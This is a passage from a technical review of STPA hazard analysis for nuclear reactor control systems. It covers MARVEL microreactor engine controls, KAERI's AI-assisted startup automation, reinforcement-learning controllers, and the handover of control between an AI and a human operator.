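| STOP does not reach the engine | Wiring fault, data corruption | Denial of service | Divide and monitor the network |
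| STOP arrives late | Wiring fault, data corruption | Denial of service | Divide and monitor the network |
| Engine receives a different command | Data corruption, signals arriving in the wrong order | Spoofing | Divide and monitor the network |
| **Controlled process** | | | |
| Engine receives conflicting commands | Panel set to "Local" and button pressed by mistake | The same, on purpose | Lock the panel |
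| Engine receives STOP but keeps running | Engine fault | None | Inspection and monitoring |

(A denial-of-service attack floods a network until real messages cannot get through. Spoofing means sending false messages that look genuine.)

If the engine's status reads "off" while it is running, the control unit has a false process model, and nothing prompts it to send the stop command. One cause can also fall under two headings. A local panel in the wrong position can cut off the engine's status and let someone at the engine override the control room.

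Some of the remedies are weaker than they appear. Eggers and colleagues count the manual stop circuit as relevant to every scenario, but operators have to know they need it, and they may see the same false "off" status that the control unit receives. A second stop signal also might not work on an engine that ignored the first because of its own fault. The intermediate cooling system does not have this weakness, because it can cut the engine off from the reactor's heat even if the engine doesn't stop.

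The analysis also omits the operator as a controller. The control system sends the STOP command after an automatic trip, but operators have to send it when they start the shutdown. An operator used to the automatic sequence could easily forget to send it, or assume that the engines had already stopped. The 14 scenarios include people choosing wrong settings or pressing the wrong button, but not an operator failing to send the command. Thomas's format requires the analyst to name the source of each command, so following it would have required a separate search for each controller.

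Only the first three scenarios concern the control unit. If an AI replaced it, analysts would have to rewrite those three and check how the AI reacts to missing or false feedback, but the wiring, network and engine could still go wrong in the same ways. This may come up in practice. Crawford (2026), in *Instrumentation and Sensors*, describes work in the same government programme on microreactor controls for autonomous operation, and other researchers have already trained an AI to start up and shut down a simulated reactor.

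### Engine damage and lost power

The engine's supplier had already added the flow sensor to protect the engine against running without cooling water. But the sensor's voltage travels along a wire to the control unit, which converts it into litres per minute. Air in the water circuit, a loose pin or a wrong calibration could make the flow look adequate when it is not. Eggers and colleagues suggest a second flow switch, wired to the engine through a relay, bypassing the control unit. They would set it to act at a lower flow than the control unit does, so that the two do not conflict in normal use.

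This remedy brings a new danger, as they acknowledge in general terms. A faulty switch could stop a working engine while the reactor is at power, which is the third UCA. Their scenarios for that UCA include false flow and temperature readings, a wrong signal from the network, an operator's mistake at the local panel, and a drop in voltage on the emergency stop connection, but not the new switch. They list nothing under the control path heading, although a corrupted message on the cable between the control unit and the engine could presumably stop the engine too.

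An engine that stops at power leaves heat in the reactor, and the protection system trips the reactor when the coolant gets too hot. Eggers and colleagues point out that the trip is the correct response, but they keep the UCA on the list because lost generation can also count as a loss. The danger to people seems small. In *Instrumentation and Control Overview & Update*, Heim (2026) calls MARVEL "walk away safe" because the fuel's natural response to heat and passive heat loss to the surroundings are sufficient if cooling is lost. Neither would help with overcooling, where the reactor loses heat too quickly.

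### Accidents and attacks in one analysis

Many methods of analysing cyber risk start with the attacker. The analyst describes who might attack and how, then estimates how likely each attack is to succeed. Eggers and colleagues consider the possible attack routes too numerous to list. They would rather control what an action can do to the plant, whether or not anyone intended it. If a STOP command never arrives, the engine keeps running whether the cause was a loose wire or a denial-of-service attack, so one list of UCAs covers both.

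Some remedies also work against both faults and attacks. A stop circuit with its own wiring, for example, still works when either one takes down the network. Eggers and colleagues combine STPA with Cyber-Informed Engineering, which uses changes to the physical design, as well as passwords and network barriers, to limit what a digital fault or attack can do.

There is also an organisational reason. *Security-Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Eggers, O'Rear and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on MARVEL, describes a typical conflict. Security engineers want a device that lets data pass in only one direction, while control engineers need data to flow both ways. If the two groups work separately, they may discover the conflict late, when changes are expensive.

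Treating accidents and attacks together hides one difference between them. Independent faults rarely coincide, but an attacker can cause several at once, for example by blocking the STOP command while sending a false "off" status so that nobody notices. The table has a row for each of these but none for the combination. A security specialist would probably also object that none of the proposed security measures applies to design flaws, even though the table lists supply chain attacks as a cause of them. That leaves only testing and the other general remedies to deal with malicious code already inside the control unit when it is delivered.

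### A failed software link

Eggers and colleagues had planned to test their remedies. They wanted to record the UCAs and the plant's design in Innoslate, a program for managing engineering requirements, and connect it to Simulink, which simulates physical systems. They could then have changed the design and compared the risk before and after.

The connection failed because Innoslate could call a small calculation and display the number it returned, but could not pass a design to Simulink. The calculation files also had to be on Innoslate's server, where most of the laboratory's staff did not have permission to put them. The team could not export the designs either, because the two programs used incompatible formats, and would have had to redraw every model by hand. They stopped this part of the work and started again with Simulink and related tools from the same company.

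By September 2025 the team had a working model of an engine, its control unit and its cooling circuits, but could not yet use it to test the UCAs. The model represented the reactor only as a heat source, so it could not show how overcooling would affect the reactor's metal, and its maximum motor speeds were placeholders. The team had not simulated any of the remedies, and three of the six UCAs, all those about timing, had no scenarios. The operating procedures did not exist yet, so the team had to infer from other documents when an operator would send the command.

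*Semi-Automation of Model-Based Engineering for Cybersecurity by Design*, a set of progress slides from April 2026 (Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues, 2026), showed a model with all four engines and an example of reducing UCAs by redesigning the network. The team was also using a large language model to help carry out the STPA. It still had to improve the connection between the STPA results and the simulation, and finish linking the engine model to a detailed simulation of the reactor.

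### The design changes

Meanwhile, the MARVEL designers moved the engines away from the reactor and put two heat exchangers in between. Nuclear News reports that in tests, engines mounted on the reactor shook so badly that one engineer feared for the building. Eggers and colleagues note that the possible overcooling event was another reason for the change. The change added an intermediate cooling system, one of the remedies they list, but they do not say that STPA prompted it, so it is weak evidence for the method.

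The new layout also makes part of the analysis outdated. A fact sheet from Idaho National Laboratory (2025) describes a secondary circuit with pumps, whereas the older design relied on natural circulation. A pump that keeps running after a trip might now overcool the reactor, so the pump commands need their own UCAs. The STOP command may change as well. Baker and colleagues tested two new ways of stopping the engine, and both worked at low and high temperatures, but the supplier warned that it would not support the software method in future.

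Eggers and colleagues had proposed dividing the network into separate zones as their main protection against lost, late and false messages. But *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor* (Oncken and Eggers, 2026) describes the actual network as "largely flat", meaning that it has few internal barriers, though it is isolated from outside networks. Isolation makes a remote attack much harder, but it offers less protection against an infected maintenance laptop or a faulty device that floods the network from inside.

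Under the present plans, the circuit that trips the reactor is hardwired and counts as safety equipment, while Heim lists engine control among the non-safety systems still to be added for full power. *Safety Checks Approved for MARVEL Reactor* (gHale, 2026) explains that the safety analysis the US Department of Energy approved in September 2026 covers only a first chain reaction at almost zero power, with no coolant in the reactor. The fuel had arrived by 19 November, and *TRIGA fuel for DOE’s MARVEL microreactor delivered to Idaho National Laboratory* (J News Network, 2026) gives two official dates for that first test, December 2026 and 2027. Idaho National Laboratory expects full-power operation in 2028, when the engines will first cool a hot reactor.

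## An AI that starts up and shuts down a reactor

A pressurised water reactor at full power runs largely on automatic control, but operators still start it up and shut it down mostly by hand. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018) report in *Study on Automation System for Startup and Shutdown Mode using Artificial Intelligence* that human error caused 15% of reactor trips in South Korea over 20 years, and that about half of those errors happened during startup or shutdown. Their employer, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), set out to automate both operations. Kwon, Kim and Koo (2020) then applied STPA to the resulting system in *Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System*. Part of this system learned its behaviour from data, unlike the controllers of the steam valve and the MARVEL engines.

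### Written rules and a neural network

Most of the KAERI system is an expert system, a program that follows written rules, here based on the plant's operating procedures. Kwon and colleagues use a neural network for one stage, when a steam bubble forms in the pressuriser as the plant warms up from cold shutdown. They chose a neural network because operators carry out this stage differently depending on their experience.

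In normal operation, the pressuriser has water at the bottom and steam at the top, but at the beginning of startup it is full of water. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers for Automatic Cold Shutdown* (2022), a study from Chosun University and KAERI, describes how operators create the steam. They switch on the heaters and start a coolant pump, which warms the primary circuit. This would raise the pressure, so they let water out through a letdown valve to keep the pressure between 25 and 29 kg/cm², about 24 to 28 times atmospheric pressure. According to the study, the water in the pressuriser starts to boil at about 200 °C, although steam tables put the boiling point at this pressure nearer 225 °C. The water level falls and steam fills the space above it. Operators can then lower the pressure with the spray, and they hold the level at 50% by adjusting the charging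 flow, the flow of water pumped into the circuit. The whole operation normally takes eight hours.

The procedure gives the pressure band, but it is difficult to write a rule for how far to open a valve at each moment. KAERI therefore used a recurrent neural network, which processes readings in sequence and retains information from earlier ones. The researchers worked with a simulator of a plant with three coolant loops.

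In an early trial, Kim and colleagues compared the network's output with target values. The network predicted the timing of three coolant pumps to within a second. It also closely followed the target position of one pressure-control valve for 1,400 seconds, but then diverged from it, which they attribute to the training data. They left simulator feedback for later work, so the trial does not show how the wrong valve position would have affected the pressure. It is still a small example of a network giving a wrong output when nothing has broken.

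### Five hazards and a table

Kwon and colleagues list the same four losses as Thomas, and their first four hazards are the ones Thomas used for the steam valve. They add a fifth, "AI Software failure".

Not all of the borrowed hazards suit the new system. Reactor shutdown is a reasonable hazard for a valve on a running plant, but half of this system's job is to shut the reactor down, and the reactor has not started yet when the steam bubble forms. "Unplanned shutdown" would have been better. Kwon and colleagues connect the fifth hazard only to equipment damage and lost generation, but a bad command from the AI could presumably also overheat the reactor, which they connect to all four losses.

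They derive UCAs only for the fifth hazard and publish some of them. The first two columns below condense their table, and the third classifies each entry in STPA terms.

| Safety measure | Listed as an unsafe control action | What it is in STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant computers and software | The backup computer does not take over after a failure | A safeguard that does not work |
| Planning, testing and commissioning | They are insufficient or absent | A flaw in development |
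| Robust system design | A single failure takes the whole system down | A component failure and its effect |
| Design and maintenance processes | Requirements are unclear, or nobody verifies the software properly | A flaw in development |
| Training data | The data are insufficient or contain errors | A possible cause of a UCA |
| Switch to manual operation | The switch does not work when the AI software fails | A correct command that does not take effect |

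For this part, Kwon and colleagues cite two sources, the steam valve study and Kannos and Valdez Banda's (2019) report on the hazards of autonomous ships. The ship report may explain why most of the entries would apply equally well to a ship's computer. None of them mentions pressure, temperature, a valve or a heater.

### What "AI software failure" leaves out

"AI Software failure" doesn't fit STPA's definition of a hazard, although Kwon and colleagues define hazards almost the same way. It is a component failure, like "the door sensor fails" in the train example. The program could crash while every valve is in a safe position, without harming the plant. It could also raise the pressure too far while running without any fault.

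Planning and testing do not fit the method either, because they are not commands to a process. An analyst could include them by adding the developer to the control structure as another controller. The developer's command might be "release the software", which is unsafe when verification is incomplete. This would at least identify who has to prevent the problem and when.

The more serious omission is a network that works exactly as trained and still gives a harmful command. STPA is meant to catch such cases, but an analysis that begins with software failure leaves them out. The proposed safeguards have the same gap. A backup computer running the same network on the same readings would send the same bad command. Switching to manual could help, but Kwon and colleagues intend it for cases where the AI software has failed, and a network that is still running produces no failure signal to trigger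 it. (Handing a plant back to an operator also has dangers of its own.)

Two of the entries could become proper UCAs with a little more work. For example, "transform from automatic operation to manual operation is not working" could become "the automation system does not hand control to the operator when pressure is outside the permitted band". The new version includes a controller, a command and a context, and it applies whether or not the software has failed.

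Kwon and colleagues present their study as a pilot application in a short conference paper, so it is fair to judge it as an early attempt. They were right to include the training data, which an analysis designed for conventional software might have missed. But no one can test the requirement "sufficient software learning data are required", because it does not specify what the data must be sufficient for.

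A later KAERI paper, *Study on Reactor Operation Automation System with AI based Program Application* (Bae, Hur and Koo, 2023), describes a startup and shutdown system that KAERI checked on a simulator of the APR-1400, a large Korean reactor. The system uses written rules to carry out the procedures and a neural network to detect abnormal conditions. It is not allowed to intervene in an emergency, but Bae and colleagues want engineers to evaluate whether a wrong decision by the system could prevent or delay entry into the emergency procedures. That question is nearly a UCA, since it includes a command that comes late or not at all and a context in which that matters.

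Bae and colleagues also classify the system as non-safety equipment and require it to be physically, electrically and functionally independent of the safety systems, with independent data connections. These measures stop a fault in one system from spreading to the other, but the automation system can still send the plant into a state that the safety systems have to deal with, because both act on the same reactor.

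### Redoing the pressuriser analysis

The short example below illustrates what Kwon and colleagues could have produced by starting from the plant. It is not an analysis of KAERI's actual design. In the example, written rules switch the heaters and a neural network sets the charging and letdown valves, roughly as in the 2022 study.

The hazard is that pressure in the primary circuit exceeds the limit for the reactor vessel at its current temperature. Steel is more brittle when cold, so a cold vessel tolerates less pressure than a hot one. Exceeding the limit could crack the vessel and, at worst, release radioactive material. The risk is highest before the steam bubble forms. Water hardly compresses, so when the pressuriser is full, even a small excess of incoming water or a little extra heat can raise the pressure quickly. (The 29 kg/cm² in the procedure is the top of the operating band. The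 vessel's limit is a separate figure.)

| | Controller | Command | How it is unsafe | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Network | Open the letdown valve further | Not given | The pressuriser is full, the heaters are on and pressure is close to the vessel's limit |
| UCA-2 | Network | Increase charging flow | Given | The pressuriser is full, pressure is close to the limit and the letdown flow cannot remove the extra water |
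| UCA-3 | Rules | Heat the pressuriser | Applied too long | The pressuriser is full and the letdown flow has stopped |
| UCA-4 | Network | Reduce letdown flow | Given | The pressuriser is full, pressure is close to the limit and the water is still expanding |

UCA-3 involves both controllers. The procedure calls for the heaters to be on during warm-up, so the rules may be correct as written. The network's command to close the letdown valve a moment earlier may also have been correct. But running the heaters with the valve closed is dangerous, and reviewers who check the rules and the network separately could miss it. One remedy is to make the letdown flow an input to the heater rule.

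The contexts also show what information the controllers need. In the 2022 study, the network that controls pressure receives the pressure, the water level, the positions of the letdown and spray valves, and the distance to the edges of the pressure band. It does not receive the temperature or the state of the heaters. The missing temperature does not matter as long as the whole band stays below the vessel's limit throughout the warm-up, but someone has to confirm that. An open valve also does not guarantee flow, because debris could block the letdown pipe without changing the valve's position reading.

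A complete analysis would need to include low pressure as a second hazard. Otherwise, a controller could avoid all four UCAs by keeping the letdown valve wide open, and the pressure would fall below the band.

### A cause in the training data

The next step is to ask why UCA-1 might happen. The controller in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers for Automatic Cold Shutdown* learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. For a pressure *p* inside the band, the reward was:

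(1 − |*p* − 27| / 2)²

It is 1 in the middle of the band, at 27 kg/cm², and falls to 0 at either edge. If the pressure left the band, the training run ended. The controller trained for about 2,000 runs, which took 84 hours.

Ending a training run at the edge of the pressure band teaches the network to stay inside the band but gives it no practice at bringing the pressure back. If the letdown valve sticks briefly, or an operator switches on the automation when the pressure is already 30 kg/cm², the network has to open, close or hold its valves in a situation it never encountered in training. It may correctly open the letdown valve, because it learned to do so as the pressure approached 29 kg/cm². But it may also hold or close the valve, even when the software, computer and sensors are all working.

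A network that imitates operators could have the same gap for another reason. Competent operators seldom let the pressure get close to the limit, so records of their work would contain few examples of recovery.

The resulting safety constraint is that, while the pressuriser is full of water, the automation system must open the letdown valve further whenever pressure exceeds a set value below the vessel's limit. The developers could start some training runs outside the band and let them continue until the pressure recovers, which would make the right response more likely but not guarantee it. They could also write a rule that overrides the network's letdown command when pressure exceeds the set value. KAERI's design already combines rules with a network, and engineers could test such a rule without understanding how the network reaches its decisions.

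The override also needs an analysis, because it works only if the pressure reading is correct, the letdown pipe is unblocked, and it acts in time. The controller in the 2022 study could move its valves only once every ten seconds, which was fast enough for a normal warm-up but might be too slow for a full pressuriser after a fault.

This job may not need a network. The 2022 study compared its learned controller with PID control, the standard industrial method, which adjusts a valve according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. A PID controller tuned by reinforcement learning performed best, with the smallest errors in pressure and level, and it generally reached the targets soonest. The learned controller moved the valves less often, which reduces wear, but using AI only for the tuning has a clear advantage for safety analysis because the finished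 controller follows a known formula with three fixed numbers for each valve.

### AI at the controls by late 2026

Korean researchers have continued to work on startup. Kim, Bae and Lee (2023) describe a system of blocks in which AI agents carry out the individual tasks. Other groups have concentrated on load-following, or changing a reactor's power to match demand.

Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated Holos-Quad, a microreactor design with eight control drums and a heat output of 22 megawatts. In short power changes, the learned controller followed the target more closely than a PID controller and coped better with noisy power measurements. PID was more accurate over 300 minutes. On that timescale the main influence is xenon, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons and builds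 up over hours. Although the learned controller had trained only on short power changes, its error stayed within 1%.

Tunkle and colleagues take this as evidence that the controller generalises well. The result is encouraging, but a hazard analyst would want to know how the controller performs under the worst combination of xenon, power and drum position, which a few long runs may not include.

A more basic limitation is that the simulation treats the neutrons in the core as a single population and ignores differences between one part of the core and another. Tunkle and colleagues found that a single learned agent could not move the drums independently while keeping the reactor symmetrical, whereas several agents working together could. But if one drum turned the wrong way, the simulation could not represent one side of the core becoming hotter than the other. University of Michigan's *reinforcement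 learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) lists more detailed simulation among the next steps.

Researchers can also add a learned controller to the conventional one instead of replacing it. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* describes a learned signal that supplements PID control of a steam generator's outlet temperature during fast power changes. STPA treats these as two controllers acting on one process, so the analyst has to check what happens when their control actions oppose each other.

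In 2026 the work reached a real reactor, PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. It was the first that the NRC licensed to operate with fully digital controls, according to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026). In July, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a team had adjusted the reactor's power automatically from Idaho. The commands moved an auxiliary control rod to even out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at Purdue had to move a rod by hand.

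The test used AI only in its second stage, when the team added a reinforcement learning model to an ordinary digital control loop. The laboratory describes the model as running in software that simulates the reactor's physics, while Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model itself as simulating the physics. Neither account explains how the model's output led to rod movements or compares the model's performance with the ordinary loop's. The test is therefore better evidence that an AI model can be connected to a reactor's control loop than that AI controls a reactor well.

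The reactor's own safety systems could override the controller throughout. STPA would still require an analyst to list the controller's unsafe commands, such as withdrawing the rod when power is already above its target. The control loop connected Indiana, Idaho and a cloud computing site in Virginia, so a network delay could cause such a command by leaving the controller with an old power reading.

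China's plans are broader but at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a road map for using AI in its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). The core of such a system cannot sustain a chain reaction without extra neutrons from a particle accelerator. According to the Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026), the plan covers everything from design to maintenance, and control of the physical system is one of its five layers. The facility meant to test ADANES is still under construction.

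A Chinese news item, 第一财经's *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026), reports that the control function is meant to keep the accelerator's beam stable over long periods. The reactor's power depends on the beam, so an AI that adjusts the beam also controls the reactor, and its commands would need the same analysis as commands that move control rods.

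## Handing control between an AI and an operator

Kwon and colleagues included a switch to manual operation in their safeguards, but the switch has its own risk. An operator who has watched an AI run a process for hours may have to take over within seconds, probably because something is going wrong. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to this transfer of control, which they call control takeover, in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*.

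Mascherona and colleagues, of the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, argue that a nuclear plant can reach high levels of automation only if control can pass between AI and human, in either direction, at an acceptable risk. Small modular reactors, which manufacturers can build largely in a factory, rely heavily on passive safety. This uses physical effects such as natural circulation instead of pumps and human action. They point out that passive measures cannot deal with every accident, so a person or an automated system still has to act. Little else in their analysis is specific to small reactors.

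They define the automation hazard as an inadequate transfer of responsibilities between machine and human that leads to a temporary or permanent loss of control over radiological hazards. They use "radiological hazards" to mean inadequate control of radiation exposure, radioactive material or radioactive waste. A transfer can be inadequate because it takes too long, happens spontaneously, goes wrong or remains incomplete.

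An inadequate transfer of control is a better starting point than "AI Software failure", because a transfer can go wrong while the software, the operator and the equipment all do what their designers expected. But it doesn't quite fit STPA's definition of a hazard, because a transfer is an event, not a state. An example of a state would be "Nobody is controlling the reactor's power, or two controllers are working against each other". The wording matters when the analyst links unsafe control actions to the hazard. "The AI does not request a takeover" leads to an inadequate transfer almost by definition, so linking the two doesn't show what happens to the reactor.

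### Five levels of automation

Mascherona and colleagues adapt their levels from earlier nuclear scales:

| Level | Who controls the process | What the other party does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Operator | Nothing |
| 2. Basic automation | Operator | The machine supplies alarms, displays and trends |
| 3. Intermediate automation | Operator and machine share control | The operator can override the machine or step in when a fallback trigger appears |
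| 4. High automation | Machine | The operator supervises constantly and steps in during an emergency or at the machine's request |
| 5. Full automation | Machine | People make only strategic decisions, for example about maintenance |

A fallback trigger is a condition that should cause control to pass to the other party. The paper's examples are a breached safety margin, a fault in the automation, and a plant state outside the range the designers planned for.

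Control can pass between the operator and the machine only at levels 3 and 4, because the operator always has it at levels 1 and 2 and the machine always has it at level 5. At level 3 the machine does routine tasks and reports significant events, while the AI optimises the process and looks for early signs of trouble. At level 4 the AI makes most decisions itself, but it must summarise its actions and alert a human when it needs one. Mascherona and colleagues think the level 4 operator's main difficulty is staying ready to intervene and understanding complex AI decisions under time pressure.

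The levels make more sense for a single function than for a whole plant, because one reactor may have automatic pressure control and manual startup. Operators also had to take over from automatic systems before AI. The paper's example, an incomplete transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, happened at a conventional plant. Even a level 5 reactor would presumably have to switch to human control for some maintenance and back afterwards.

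Mascherona and colleagues rule out full autonomy for nuclear plants as impractical. Bye (2026), of the Halden research project in Norway, is a little more open to it. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye thinks an autonomous reactor might be acceptable deep underground in a remote place, or on the moon, but expects normal industrial plants to need some human oversight.

### Seven actions and 28 cells

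The paper assumes seven control actions, which do not depend on the plant's design:

1. The operator watches for fallback triggers.
2. The AI watches for fallback triggers, including faults in itself.
3. The AI requests a takeover by the operator.
4. The operator asks the AI to give back control.
5. The operator takes over from the AI.
6. The operator passes control to the AI.
7. The AI takes over from the operator.

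The table below has 28 cells, one for each combination of seven actions and four types of UCA. Mascherona and colleagues publish only a fragment of their results, which fills 17 cells. The table adds ten entries, each marked "Added", and the remaining cell does not apply.

| Action | Unsafe if not given | Unsafe if given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
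| 1. Operator watches | The AI is in control | *Added:* The operator watches for the wrong triggers | *Added:* The operator starts watching after a trigger has appeared | The operator goes on watching a trigger instead of taking over |
| 2. AI watches | The AI does not watch, or misses or misreads a trigger | The AI watches for the wrong triggers | *Added:* The AI starts watching only some time after it has taken control | The AI stops watching before the takeover has begun or finished |
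| 3. AI requests takeover | A trigger is present | *Added:* No trigger is present, and only the AI can control this phase safely | A trigger has been present for too long, or a critical phase that needs the operator has begun | *Added:* The alarm stops before the operator notices it |
| 4. Operator asks for control back | A trigger is present | No trigger is present, and the process is in a critical phase that needs the AI | A trigger has been present for too long | Not applicable |
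| 5. Operator takes over | The AI has asked, and a critical trigger is present | No trigger is present, and the operator is not ready | *Added:* Manual action can no longer recover the process | The operator does not complete the takeover |
| 6. Operator passes control to AI | Only the AI can control this phase safely | A trigger is present | *Added:* The AI does not yet have current readings | *Added:* The operator hands over some functions, and nobody controls the rest |
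| 7. AI takes over | Only the AI can control this phase safely, or the operator is inactive or incapacitated | *Added:* The operator is acting correctly | The critical phase has begun, or the operator has been inactive for too long | *Added:* The AI keeps control after the operator has recovered and asked for it |

The paper lists the incomplete takeover under the operator's request for control (action 4). It fits action 5 better, because a request is usually a single button press. A press has no duration, so the last cell for action 4 is empty. An alarm has a duration, so the last cell for action 3 is filled.

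The published fragment covers an AI that takes over too late or not at all, but not one that takes over from an operator who is acting correctly. This is probably the most important case to add. An AI that treats inactivity as incapacity could easily make this mistake. An operator may be right to wait for a reading to settle, but to the AI this could look the same as an operator who has fainted.

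Actions 5 and 7 also conflict. Each party can override the other, yet the paper makes the human the fallback at level 3 in all cases. If the AI takes over from an operator it has classified as incapacitated, and the operator immediately takes control back, the design has to determine which command takes priority. Otherwise control could go back and forth while the process drifts. The priority module did this job for the steam valve, and it had loss scenarios of its own.

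Action 6 contains the same kind of conflict that Thomas found in the valve tables. Suppose the AI develops a fault during a phase that only it can control safely. Passing control to the AI is unsafe because the fault is a trigger, but not passing it is also unsafe because the operator cannot control this phase. Resolving this conflict requires a third option, such as tripping the reactor, but none of the seven actions puts the plant into a state that needs neither the AI nor the operator. Mascherona and colleagues list fail-safes among their remedies but do not say what they would be.

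*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) has a similar table for cars, which includes the automated system's response to a driver's request for control, where a missing response is unsafe. Mascherona and colleagues include the operator's request but not the AI's reply, so their table has no cell for a plant AI that ignores the request. The car table also has an entry for a system that gives the driver too much information. But it marks a driver's request for control as "NA" in the "providing" column, where the nuclear study finds a danger. That difference is reasonable if a car has no phase that only the computer can handle, whereas some reactor transients may be too fast for people.

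### Watching is not a command

Watching for triggers sends nothing to the process, so actions 1 and 2 are about how a controller uses feedback and updates its process model.

Action 3 is doubtful too, at least at level 4, where the operator supervises the AI. The *STPA Handbook* discusses a pilot who declares an emergency. Air traffic control has to respond, but the pilot does not control it, and the declaration counts as feedback. An AI that asks its supervisor to take over is in much the same position.

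According to the handbook, confusing control with feedback usually does little harm, because the next step of STPA looks for missing and late feedback anyway. "The operator is not watching" would turn up there as a reason why the operator does not take over. But one event then appears several times among the seven actions. If an operator is looking at the wrong screen when a trigger appears, the first cells of actions 1, 4 and 5 may all apply at once, and a reader who counts UCAs will overestimate how many different problems the analysis found.

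The contexts are a more serious weakness. "A trigger is present" and "critical phase" are too vague to test until someone names the plant, the process and the trigger. For the KAERI startup system, the late request could be written as "The AI requests a takeover when the pressuriser is full, letdown flow has stopped, and pressure will reach the vessel's limit before the operator can act", which an engineer could test. Mascherona and colleagues did not analyse a real plant, and they suggest automated reactor startup as the next case.

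### Who is in charge?

The UCA table covers one action by one party at a time, but a handover also depends on whether the two parties agree. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) treat transfer of authority as one of nine ways controllers can work together, and look for unsafe combinations of the controllers' commands. Two controllers that can each give or withhold two commands produce 2⁴ = 16 combinations to check in each context. A second table covers the order in which commands start and end.

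In his doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin developed this into a method that looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. He tried it on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Nobody seems to have applied it to a reactor yet.

The simplest version for a control room needs only four states. The illustrative table below, which does not come from any of these studies, compares the operator's belief about who is in charge with the AI's process model.

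| | AI's process model: operator in charge | AI's process model: AI in charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator believes: operator in charge** | The operator controls the process | Both control the process, and their commands may conflict |
| **Operator believes: AI in charge** | Nobody controls the process | The AI controls the process, and the operator supervises |

A single missed message can leave nobody in control. The AI requests a takeover, changes its status to standby and stops sending commands, but the operator has not noticed the alarm. No component has failed, and both the AI and the operator are acting correctly on the information they have. Both try to control the process at once when the operator starts to move a valve by hand and the AI, which has received no signal that it lost control, moves the valve back.

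Many designers would put in a selector switch that lets only one party's commands through. This removes the state in which both control the process, but adds a third thing that can be out of step. With two parties and a switch there are eight states:

- In two, the operator, the AI and the switch all agree, and the handover has worked.
- In two, the selected party controls the process while the other sends commands that have no effect.
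- In four, nobody controls the process, because the switch selects a party that is standing by.

In two of those last four cases, the operator and the AI agree about who has control, but both are wrong. For example, both treat the AI as being in control while the switch is still set to "manual". Asking them to confirm who has control would not reveal the problem. They need feedback from the switch itself or, better, from the valve or rod being controlled.

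Control lapses if the first controller stops before the second starts, and overlaps if it stops afterwards, so designers also have to choose the order. A sensible default is for the party giving up control to keep it until the other has confirmed, with a fixed rule for whose command takes priority in the meantime. But this default fails when a fault in the AI causes the handover, because the faulty AI stays in control until the operator confirms. In that case the plant needs a different response, such as holding the valves still or tripping the reactor, and which of these is safe depends on the process. For example, holding a letdown valve still is a poor choice if the pressuriser is full and pressure is rising.

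### Enough time to take over

Several cells in the UCA table contain the words "too long" or "no longer". Thomas's advice about timing words applies here too, and one way to follow it is with a time budget. Let T be the time between the first sign of a dangerous condition and the last moment at which an action can still prevent the hazard. A takeover by the operator can succeed only if

detection + request + reorientation + action < T

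Detection ends when the AI or a monitor registers the trigger. The request ends when the operator notices the alarm. During reorientation, the operator works out what the process is doing and what the AI has already done. Action includes choosing a command, giving it, and waiting for the plant to respond.

The numbers in this second illustration are invented:

| Stage | Average time | Standard deviation |
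|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 s | 2 s |
| Request | 3 s | 1 s |
| Reorientation | 17 s | 4 s |
| Action | 10 s | 2 s |
| Total | 35 s | 5 s |

If T is 40 seconds, the average takeover finishes with five seconds to spare, but the times vary. If the stages vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(2² + 1² + 4² + 2²) = 5 seconds. If the total also follows a normal distribution, about 16% of takeovers will take longer than 40 seconds. To reduce this to 0.1%, T would have to be about 50 seconds.

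Assuming that the four stages vary independently makes the takeover look safer than it is, because a confusing fault probably slows detection, reorientation and action together. If all four stages always ran slow or fast together, their standard deviations would add up to 9 seconds, and about 29% of takeovers would miss the 40-second limit. An average takeover time measured in simulator exercises that operators expected would therefore be weak evidence that the takeover is safe.

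In this example, reorientation takes almost half the total time, so a louder alarm would save little. A display that continuously shows what the AI is doing and why might save more. The designers can also set the trigger earlier, which leaves more of T for the later stages. But an earlier trigger produces more unnecessary requests, and each of these may hand the process to an operator who is not ready for it or lead operators to ignore the next request.

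For some processes, no arrangement of alarms and displays will let the operator respond within T. The operator then cannot be the fallback, whatever the automation level, and the response has to come from the protection system or from passive safety. The paper's definition of level 3, in which the human is always the fallback, therefore suits only processes that take minutes or hours to go wrong. Since T depends on the process and its current state, a plant could have both kinds of process, and one process could be slow enough for the operator in normal operation but too fast during startup.

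The time budget also applies when the AI takes over from the operator. The AI may reorient very quickly, but it could take much longer to detect that a takeover is needed, because it has to distinguish an incapacitated operator from one who is choosing to wait. Requiring the operator to press a button periodically would help, but it would also add a task at busy moments.

### Causes and remedies

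Mascherona and colleagues group the causes by where they arise:

- **In the AI.** Feedback may be wrong, badly delivered or missing. The hardware may lose power, overheat, fail at random or suffer radiation damage. The software may have wrong requirements or incomplete training data. The controller may also receive more data than it can handle, give priority to less important tasks, or treat noise in a sensor signal as real.
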